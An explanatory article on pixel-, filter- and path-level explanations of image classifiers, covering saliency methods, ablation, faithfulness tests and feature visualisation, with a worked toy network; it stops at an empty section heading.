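# Pixel-level, filter-level and path-level explanations of neural networks

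## What do pixel-level, filter-level and path-level explanations each explain?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "tabby" or "airliner", to a photograph. Since the early 2010s the best ones have been neural networks, which compute the label through a long sequence of multiplications and additions. An automatic training procedure sets the constants in these calculations, called weights. The people who run that procedure can read every weight but usually cannot say why a photograph got its label. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this difficulty to training, in which people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

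For a network that labels photographs, pixel-level explanations show which parts of a photograph mattered to the label. Filter-level explanations show what a single filter, one of the network's many internal pattern detectors, responds to. Path-level explanations trace the evidence through successive filters to the network's answer.

### From pixels to a class score

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) described VGG-16, a network with a very regular design. Interpretability researchers later used the network as a standard test subject. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Its output is 1,000 numbers, one for each category in a competition dataset of 1.3 million labelled training photographs.

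The network has 13 convolutional layers in between, each of which is a set of filters. A filter in the first layer has 27 weights, a 3-by-3 grid for each of the three colours, plus a constant called the bias. The network lays the filter over a 3-by-3 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, and adds up the products and the bias. It then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which changes negative totals to zero and leaves others unchanged. Repeating this at every position produces a grid of numbers called the filter's feature map or channel. Each filter produces one channel, and much of the literature uses "filter" and "channel" interchangeably.

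The first layer has 64 filters, so it outputs 64 channels. Each filter in the second layer has 576 weights covering a 3-by-3 patch of all 64 channels, so its output can depend on combinations of first-layer patterns. Numbers in deeper layers also depend on larger patches of the image, 5 by 5 pixels after two stacked 3-by-3 layers and 7 by 7 after three. At five points in VGG-16, a max-pooling step keeps only the largest number in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the height and width of every channel. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) report that after training, the first layer typically detects edges and blobs of colour, while later layers detect general shapes and parts of objects.

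Three fully connected layers follow. A unit is any single component that outputs a number, called its activation. Each unit in these layers has a weight for every number it receives from the previous layer. The last layer outputs a class score for each of the 1,000 categories, and a softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Explanation methods often target a class score rather than its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the reason for this choice. The probability of "cat" also rises when the scores of other classes fall, so a method that targets the probability can end up showing what lowers the "dog" score instead of what raises the "cat" score.

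Many of these methods also rely on the gradient. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score would change if each input number rose slightly while the others stayed the same. Backpropagation computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the layers. Training uses this pass to adjust the weights, while an explanation method keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels.

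### Three questions about the same network

Pixel-level explanations show which parts of an image mattered to a network's output. If a classifier only multiplied each pixel by a weight and added up the results, the weights would show how much each pixel mattered. Simonyan and colleagues started from that case. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Drawing the size of the gradient at each pixel gives a saliency map, which shows the importance of every pixel to one output. It can be hard to represent the importance of a group of pixels with separate scores, because the group can matter even when no single pixel in it does. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give the example of a bicycle, which stays just as recognisable if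 any one pixel is deleted but becomes less recognisable if a whole wheel is.

Filter-level explanations describe what a filter in the network responds to, and use images only to probe it. Researchers collect the images that activate the filter most strongly, or synthesise an image that does so (feature visualisation), and then try to name what they find.

Path-level explanations show which filters the evidence passed through to reach the score. *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2020) argues for them with the example of an aeroplane. Even if we know that something in the bottom layers responds to blue sky and something at the top responds to aeroplanes, we don't know how the network gets from one to the other. The middle layers might assemble edges and colours into wings and windows, or they might do something else. Labelling more units does not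 answer this question, because a single unit can serve several classes. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises most path studies of vision models to date for listing important components, which shows what information the network encodes, without showing how the connections route it.

Explanations also differ in whether they concern one prediction or the whole model. Simonyan and colleagues produced both kinds in one paper. They made saliency maps for particular photographs, and they synthesised images that show what raises a class score, independent of any photograph. A description of a filter is normally a claim about the whole model, since it should hold for any image. A path-level explanation can be either kind, depending on whether it traces the route for one photograph or for every photograph of a class.

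According to Barez and colleagues, pixel-level methods take little time or computing power and are useful for debugging and first-pass auditing, but they are not enough to explain a network's internal computation. Tracing that computation takes much more computing power and researchers' time, and often reveals only part of the mechanism.

### A cat scorer small enough to check by hand

A network with three inputs and four internal units is enough to show all three questions at work. The inputs x1, x2 and x3 stand for the left ear, the right ear and the whiskers, and each runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (plainly visible). The network computes:

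- a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which is positive only when the two ears together exceed 1
- a2 = ReLU(x3), which responds to whiskers
- b1 = ReLU(a1), which passes the ear signal on
- b2 = ReLU(a2 − 2·a1), which responds to whiskers unless the ear signal suppresses it
- y = b1 + b2, the "cat" score

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1): ears and whiskers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
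| (1, 1, 0): ears only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1): whiskers only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0): one ear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.6, 1): faint ears, clear whiskers | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

For the complete face, (1, 1, 1), the gradient of y is (1, 1, 0), so a saliency map would highlight both ears but not the whiskers. At the filter level, a1 detects a pair of ears and a2 detects whiskers, and this description is the same for every photograph. At the path level, the ears contributed to the score through a1 and b1, while a1 also held b2 at zero, which kept the whiskers from contributing. The saliency map does not show whether the network suppressed the whiskers or cannot detect them at all.

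The scorer also shows the difference in scope. Its score equals x1 + x2 − 1 for inputs close to (1, 1, 1) and x3 for inputs close to (0, 0, 1). Each formula correctly explains its own prediction but doesn't help explain the other.

### The score as a sum over paths

These local formulas come from a general property of ReLU networks. A ReLU either passes its input unchanged or outputs zero, so it works like a gate that is open or shut. A path starts at one input, goes through one unit in each layer and ends at the output. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, prove that, in a network without biases, the output is exactly

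y = Σ (input at the start of the path) × (product of the weights along it) × (1 if every gate on it is open, otherwise 0),

where the sum runs over all paths. A path with all its gates open is active, and every other path contributes nothing. Biases are easy to add. Each one acts as an extra input fixed at 1, with the bias as its weight, and starts paths of its own from the unit where it sits. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, extended the formula to biases, max-pooling and connections that skip layers, which takes in VGG-16 and most later convolutional networks. Attention, the central operation of transformers, falls outside it.

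The cat scorer has seven paths, two of which start at the bias of −1 in a1.

| Path | Weight product | Share of y at (1, 1, 1) | Share of y at (0.6, 0.6, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → a1 → b1 → y | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| x2 → a1 → b1 → y | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| bias of a1 → b1 → y | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| x1 → a1 → b2 → y | −2 | 0 (b2 shut) | −1.2 |
| x2 → a1 → b2 → y | −2 | 0 (b2 shut) | −1.2 |
| bias of a1 → b2 → y | 2 | 0 (b2 shut) | 2 |
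| x3 → a2 → b2 → y | 1 | 0 (b2 shut) | 1 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.8 |

For the complete face the sum is 1 + 1 − 1. Srinivas and Fleuret reach the same total using gradients. They prove that the output of any ReLU network equals the sum of each input times its gradient, plus the sum of each bias times its gradient. The two results agree because the gradient for an input is the sum of the weight products of the active paths that start there. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) makes the same point about current networks, which become a linear function plus a constant when their gates are frozen in the pattern that one image produces.

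So a gradient-based pixel score is a path explanation with the paths added together, and adding them can hide effects that oppose each other. With faint ears, at (0.6, 0.6, 1), the table shows that the left ear adds 0.6 through b1 and takes away 1.2 through b2. The gradient for that ear is −1, which on a saliency map alone would suggest that ears count against "cat".

The bias terms matter too. In the scorer, they change a 2 to a 1. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) describes a photograph of a gazelle to which VGG-16 gives a "gazelle" score of 23.7, and the pixels alone do not account for that score either. Srinivas and Fleuret found that in practical networks the constants hidden inside normalisation layers, which rescale activations, are often much larger than the explicit biases.

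### Why someone has to choose among the paths

Seven paths fit in a table. The 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 64, 64, 128, 128, then three times 256 and six times 512 channels, which makes 4,224 channels in all. Each channel feeds every channel of the next layer, so the number of routes from a first-layer channel to a last-layer channel is the product of the 13 widths:

64² × 128² × 256³ × 512⁶ = 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10³¹.

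A computer examining a billion paths per second would need about 640 trillion years to check them all. The count is also an underestimate, because it treats each channel as a single unit, ignoring the many positions in its grid, and leaves out the fully connected layers. Even if half the channels in every layer were inactive for a given photograph, 2⁹¹ paths would remain.

The exact formula is therefore not useful as an explanation until someone selects from it. Scoring 4,224 channels is easy by comparison, so researchers usually pick out a small set of channels, or of connections between them, and report the sub-network they form, which is called a pathway. Even a pathway with only ten channels per layer would contain 10¹³ separate paths, so researchers seldom describe a pathway path by path.

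### Testing a selection

Keeping only the paths with large terms in the sum can miss what opens or shuts a gate, because the sum is computed with the gates already fixed. For the complete face, all four paths through b2 get a value of zero, but those zeros don't show that a1 keeps b2 shut, which can only be found by intervening on the network.

The standard way to interfere with a network is ablation, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines as replacing the value of one component, leaving the rest of the network as it is, and measuring how much performance changes. Setting b1 to zero on the complete face lowers y from 1 to 0, so b1 looks essential. Although a1 was the source of everything b1 passed on, setting a1 to zero leaves y at 1, because b2 is no longer suppressed and the whiskers now supply the whole score.

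The choice of replacement value matters too. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show both ears clearly and half show none, so that a1 averages 0.5. Replacing a1 with that average instead of zero makes y drop to 0.5. Li and Janson separate two effects that such experiments mix. Deletion removes information the network was using. Spoofing inserts false information, so later layers treat the image as a different one or as unlike anything in training. Zeroing a1 is a clear case of spoofing because the later layers then receive exactly the same input as they would from a picture of whiskers alone.

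*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral value. Common alternatives are to replace a component's output with its average, its value on another randomly drawn input, or its value on a version of the same input without the relevant information. Li and Janson propose using the constant that does the least damage to performance. They compared the choices on GPT-2-small, an early language model, in a task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, their constant caused 11.1% of the loss from zeroing and 33.0% of the loss from using the average. None of these constants carries any information about the input, so the extra loss from zeroing or using the average must come from spoofing. Much of a component's apparent importance under zero ablation can therefore result from the choice of zero.

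Ablation helps establish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the network computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A map that highlights a cat's ears is plausible to anyone who knows cats, even if the network relied on a sofa in the image. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Having people grade explanations for faithfulness doesn't help, because anyone able to do so would already understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because an explanation simpler than the network has to lose something,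 and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails.

In practice, researchers measure proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models, and it calls faithfulness an open validation problem. For pathways, the usual proxy is how well the network's performance is preserved. Żukowska and colleagues count a set of connections as faithful if the network does almost as well when only those connections carry values from the real image and all the others carry values from a copy with the object painted out. Passing this test shows that a pathway can produce the right answer, but not that the full network got its answer the same way. The behavior of a1 and b2 in the cat scorer is a reason to check this separately.

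## What can a saliency map over pixels show, and where does it fail?

Five ways of scoring pixels are enough to show how saliency maps work and why they disagree: the plain gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion. In the formulas below, S(x) is the network's score for one class on image x, and xᵢ is the value of pixel i.

### Five ways to score a pixel

The plain gradient gives pixel i the score ∂S/∂xᵢ, and maps usually show only its size.

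Input times gradient multiplies the gradient of the score S with respect to a pixel by the pixel's value, giving xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. In a linear classifier, this product is exactly what the pixel added to the score. A pixel with the value zero always gets an attribution of zero, however much the network depends on it.

Both methods look only at the immediate neighbourhood of the image. Once a feature is plainly visible the class score may stop rising, and the gradient is then zero even if the feature mattered. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image x̄, usually a black one, and following the gradient as the baseline fades into the photograph:

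(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program blends the two images in a few dozen proportions α, averages the gradients at those blends, and multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. The scores add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called completeness.

Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where each channel k still has a grid of activations Aᵏᵢⱼ that roughly matches the layout of the image. It first averages the gradient over each grid to get one weight per channel, and then adds up the weighted channels at every position:

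wₖ = average over all positions of ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map at position (i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

Grad-CAM then stretches the result to the size of the image. Many networks have a 7-by-7 grid at this layer, so each cell covers a 32-by-32-pixel block of a 224-by-224 image. Summing over the channels k also removes the information about which channels contributed, so Grad-CAM uses filters but doesn't explain them.

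Occlusion produces a saliency map without gradients. A program covers one patch of the image with a grey or zero-valued square, runs the network again and records how far the class score falls, then moves the square and repeats.

### The cat scorer under three methods

Every input in the complete face, (1, 1, 1), is 1, so input times gradient equals the gradient found earlier, (1, 1, 0). Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline follows the faces (α, α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1, and the gradient changes twice along this path as gates open and shut.

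| Stretch of α | State of the gates | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | a1 shut, b2 open | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | a1 and b2 open | (−1, −1, 1) |
| 2/3 to 1 | a1 open, b2 shut | (1, 1, 0) |

Each ear therefore gets −1/6 + 1/3 = 1/6, and the whiskers get 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Occlusion gives zero for all three inputs, because the whiskers supply the whole score when one ear is removed, and the ears supply it when the whiskers are removed.

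| Method | Left ear | Right ear | Whiskers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Input times gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these numbers are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to this face, occlusion measures the effect of removing one feature, and integrated gradients divides the difference in output between this face and a blank one among the features. The three methods give different scores here because ears and whiskers are each sufficient alone. The choice of baseline matters just as much. If integrated gradients starts from a face with only whiskers, (0, 0, 1), it gives all three features a score of zero. A saliency map is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which of these quantities it shows.

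The plainest advantage of saliency maps is speed. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed 13 methods on eight networks. A gradient map took 32 milliseconds on average and Grad-CAM 27, compared with about half a second for integrated gradients and 11 seconds for occlusion. A map also overlays the photograph, so people can see where the evidence was. Nobody needs to list concepts beforehand, so a map can highlight the snow behind a wolf even if no one had thought to test for snow.

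### Scrambling the network

An edge detector outlines sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network, yet its output looks very much like some saliency maps. Because of this resemblance, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what a network has learned.

The first test replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and compared each new map with the original. It covered Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on the 1,000-category ImageNet collection, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, did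 not change even when no learned weights remained.

In maps from integrated gradients and input times gradient, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar, but the ranking by signed value lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input image, which is still recognizable after being multiplied by noise.

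For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but performed at chance on new ones. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) reply that the choice of images confounds the first test. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so maps from a random network and a trained one could both reasonably highlight it. We could then learn nothing about the method from similar maps. They built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object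 from the espresso's group of categories. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso in the trained network, but both objects in a random one. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that nobody should debug a network with a method whose maps don't depend on that network. They conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between the methods people use. The confound is real, though their evidence is mostly example maps rather than measurements.

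*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the test and found that all the methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified were sensitive to the weights. The original warning therefore seems to hold best for guided backpropagation and similar methods. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and such a map can still put the importance in the wrong place. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applied the test to a network designed to be interpretable, therefore goes too far in taking the low similarity after scrambling as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

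### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct check is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and see whether the network gets worse. But the damage may come from the strange replacement values rather than the missing information, the same problem Li and Janson found with ablation inside a network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so retraining recovered about five-sixths of the lost accuracy.

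They turned this into a benchmark called remove-and-retrain. For each method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, removed the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%, and trained five networks from scratch on the result. Removing the top pixels of a good ranking should remove what any network would need, so lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. The table gives their ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels removed.

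| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| VarGrad, from plain gradients | 10.41% |

The three basic methods did worse than chance. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, did not help. Taking the variance over those copies (VarGrad) or averaging the squared gradients helped greatly, though Hooker and colleagues could not explain why.

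The methods did poorly partly because the basic rankings used signed scores, which put strongly negative pixels last. Squaring the scores before ranking made all three methods slightly better than random. The "worse than random" result therefore applies to signed maps, while many published maps show only the magnitude of the scores.

Other objections concern the benchmark itself. The retrained network is not the one that produced the map, and it can learn from whatever pixels are left. If someone removed the whiskers from every cat picture, a new network could learn to use the ears, and the whiskers would look unimportant even if the old network had relied on them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both points, but answer that a drop in accuracy very likely means the removed pixels were informative, and that testing at several levels of removal should reveal redundancy as a sudden fall in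 accuracy.

A harder problem for the remove-and-retrain benchmark is that it seems to favour blurry maps. In an experiment on small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method, which produces sharper maps. Smoothing the sharper maps closed the gap. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so the gain must come from how the benchmark works. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so removing scattered pixels leaves most of the information in place, while removing a compact region takes out a whole object. Deleting the pixels highlighted by VarGrad did tend to remove whole objects. The argument for retraining, or at least for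 distrusting deletion tests without it, is therefore stronger than the evidence for the benchmark's ranking of methods.

### What a score does not imply

In the cat scorer, integrated gradients gives the whiskers the highest score, 2/3. But as long as both ears are plainly visible, changing the whiskers to any value from 0 to 1 leaves y at 1. So the high score doesn't mean that the output depends on the whiskers in this picture.

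Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such failures are general. Their theorem covers every method that is complete, as defined above, and linear. Linear here means that if a model is just a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients qualifies, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added. (On the cat scorer, with zero for an absent feature, SHAP also gives 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.)

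The theorem is about someone who uses a feature's score to decide between two hypotheses on how the model behaves when that feature changes within some window around its present value. It needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the window, which a black image usually does. And the class of models must be rich enough to contain models that behave in any given way inside the window and follow a few straight pieces outside it, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. Under these assumptions, every decision rule based on the score satisfies

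specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of detecting the behaviour when it is there, and specificity the guaranteed rate of not reporting it when it is absent. A coin flip does equally well.

The proof uses a model that depends on only one feature. Completeness and linearity force that feature's score to equal the output at the image minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the function outside the window can give the score any desired value while leaving the behaviour inside unchanged, so a rising function and a falling one can receive the same score. The plain gradient avoids this problem because it doesn't use the baseline, and it detects local dependence perfectly for sufficiently small changes.

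Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory concerns contrived worst-case networks, which training may never produce, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of three image datasets and used saliency scores to predict whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel. Predictions from integrated gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad were all close to guessing, although the last two methods had sometimes done well on tabular data with few features. The image experiments tested pixels one at a time, so they are weak evidence about heat maps as people normally read them, which is by region. However, the theorem also extends to groups of features.

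Their remedy is to choose a specific question first, then query the network directly. For a single feature, suppose the output changes at a rate of at most L, and we want to detect a change of size ε within a distance δ. Trying n random values finds such a change with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ and gives no false alarms. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect dependence on a ten-pixel watermark over 90% of the time. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for testing a specific suspicion but not for a whole photograph.

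*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The paper works this out for tree ensembles and linear models rather than image networks, but neighbouring pixels are also correlated, so saliency maps may face the same limit.

### Current methods and vision transformers

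Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a photograph into patches and use attention to mix information between them, often across the whole image. Most saliency methods predate these networks, so their good results on convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers.

Nishankar and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. They measured how often the brightest point of a map fell inside a box around the object, and what share of the map's total brightness fell on the object itself. The table shows four of their eight networks. ResNet-50 is convolutional, and the other three are transformers. Swin-B restricts attention to local windows, and EfficientViT-B2 uses linear attention, which needs less computation.

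| Network | Gradient, peak in box | Grad-CAM, peak in box | Gradient, share on object | Grad-CAM, share on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The box measure makes every method look better than it is, since a random point lands in the box 61% of the time. Grad-CAM gets a perfect score on Swin-B even though its map puts only half its brightness on the object. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM does worse than a random point. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to linear attention, which spreads information so evenly over the last layer that the map's peak no longer marks the object. Across the eight networks, the average correlation between two networks' rankings of the methods was only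 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Attention rollout, a method designed for transformers, multiplies the attention weights across layers to estimate how much each patch contributed. On ViT-B/16, its maps were the most stable under small changes to the image, but their peaks fell inside the box only 64% of the time.

All of these figures measure whether a map highlights the object, not whether it is faithful to the network. Nishankar and colleagues also used a common faithfulness measure, which correlates pixel scores with the change in output after altering random sets of pixels. Its values ran from −0.07 to 0.09 across all methods and networks, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods. They used fewer repetitions than the default, so the null result might be specific to their set-up. But *HiLRP* (2026), a comparison of 14 methods on 10 architectures,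 also found this measure indistinguishable from noise, and found no earlier method reliable on every family of vision transformer.

Patch-removal tests do give different saliency methods different scores. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) blanks out a transformer's 196 image patches one by one, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and scores each method by the difference between the two accuracy curves. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored 0.27 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.38. The test does not retrain the network, so Hooker and colleagues' objection to plain deletion applies.

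### Do the maps help people?

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested Grad-CAM and three kinds of network built to explain themselves, with nearly 1,000 participants. Some participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Others saw four predictions for one picture, each with an explanation but no class name, and had to choose the correct one. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Both are headline figures for the study, not results for Grad-CAM alone.

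*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study's fine-grained ratings as unreliable, though mainly for networks that compare images with stored examples. A defender of saliency maps could add that the participants had to use the maps to detect errors, whereas a faithful map only shows the evidence behind a prediction, which need not look odd even when the prediction is wrong. But people who rely on a classifier's advice want to spot its errors, and the 60% figure suggests that maps can make this harder.

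Other studies asked whether maps help people anticipate what a network will do. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that participants learned from maps about some features the network was sensitive to, but got very limited help in predicting its output on new images. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A review of 68 user studies, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found that some maps helped, some had no effect and some did harm.

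Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, give the best account of when maps help. They recruited 1,150 people online. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the network's predictions, then predicted its answers on seven new pictures without any maps. While studying, each group saw maps from one of six methods, no maps, or maps of visually striking regions that had nothing to do with the network. The study included the last group in case any coloured overlay made people pay more attention, but its members did no better than those who saw no map.

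The first task used a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. After the last session, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. In the second task, on two plant families whose leaves have similar outlines, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave small but significant gains. The third task used a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method helped. The participants were not experts, and Colin and colleagues note that experts might do best with different maps.

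They also found that a standard deletion-based measure of faithfulness did not predict which maps would be useful. The relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. A better predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Snow and grass are easy to tell apart, so knowing which region the network used is enough. With two kinds of fox, a map may highlight the ears of both, and the viewer still can't tell whether the network responded to their shape, size or something else.

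## What does a single filter respond to, and how reliable are pictures of it?

A filter-level explanation may show what a saliency map does not, such as whether a network responds to the shape of a fox's ears or to their size.

### Building an image that excites a filter

Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the goal and the update rule:

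x* = argmax f(x)

x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

Here f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit on image x, and η is a small step size. The search starts from random noise. At each step, backpropagation computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, and the program adds η times this gradient to the image. The search climbs to a local maximum, where no small change to the image increases the activation, though a very different image might activate the unit more. For a filter, f is usually the average activation over its feature map. The same procedure works for a single position in the map, a whole layer or a class score.

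An unconstrained search for an image that excites a unit produces mostly fine-grained noise with no recognizable content. *Feature Visualization* (2017), whose method most later studies tested, traces part of this noise to pooling and to filters that skip positions, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still reports such artefacts in unconstrained searches.

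Researchers therefore add regularisers, which steer the search towards more natural images. One kind penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at every step, which also discourages real edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The strongest kind confines the search to images that a separate generative model can produce. Its results look the most like photographs, but it is unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

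### Following the search in the cat scorer

The cat scorer has only three inputs, so we can follow the search by hand. Each run in the table starts from a "noisy" face and keeps every input between 0 and 1. The last two runs subtract a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the inputs, as a simple regulariser.

| What the search maximises | Start (x1, x2, x3) | End | Resulting picture |
|---|---|---|---|
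| b2 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4, 1) | Whiskers, faint ears |
| b2 | (0.6, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.2) | Unchanged noise |
| y | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4, 1) | Whiskers, faint ears |
| y | (0.6, 0.6, 0.2) | (1, 1, 0.2) | Both ears, faint whiskers |
| y with penalty | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (0, 0, 1) | Whiskers only |
| y with penalty | (0.6, 0.6, 0.2) | (1, 1, 0) | Both ears only |

The first picture of b2 correctly shows whiskers without a clear pair of ears, since a clear pair would suppress the unit. The faint ears are left over from the starting noise, because their gradient was zero throughout. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) describe the same effect in full-sized networks, and they make areas transparent where the search changed little. In the second run, b2 is inactive at the start, so its gradient is zero and the search makes no progress.

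Even a correct picture of b2 doesn't help explain the complete face, (1, 1, 1), because b2 outputs zero there. The picture shows what would activate the unit, but someone still has to check whether the unit was active on the photograph being explained.

The score y has two maxima, one with whiskers and one with both ears, and both reach 1. Small uphill steps can't cross from one to the other because y drops between them. With clear whiskers and both ears at 0.75, for example, y is only 0.5. A single picture of "cat" therefore shows only one of the two ways to reach a high score. The penalty removes the leftovers, but it also ranks the whiskers picture above the ears picture, 0.9 to 0.8, although the network scores them equally.

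*Feature Visualization* looks for more than one maximum by building several images at once and rewarding differences between them. In one case, a single picture showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which pointed to fur texture instead. Photographs that strongly activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. However, rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated details.

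### Using photographs instead

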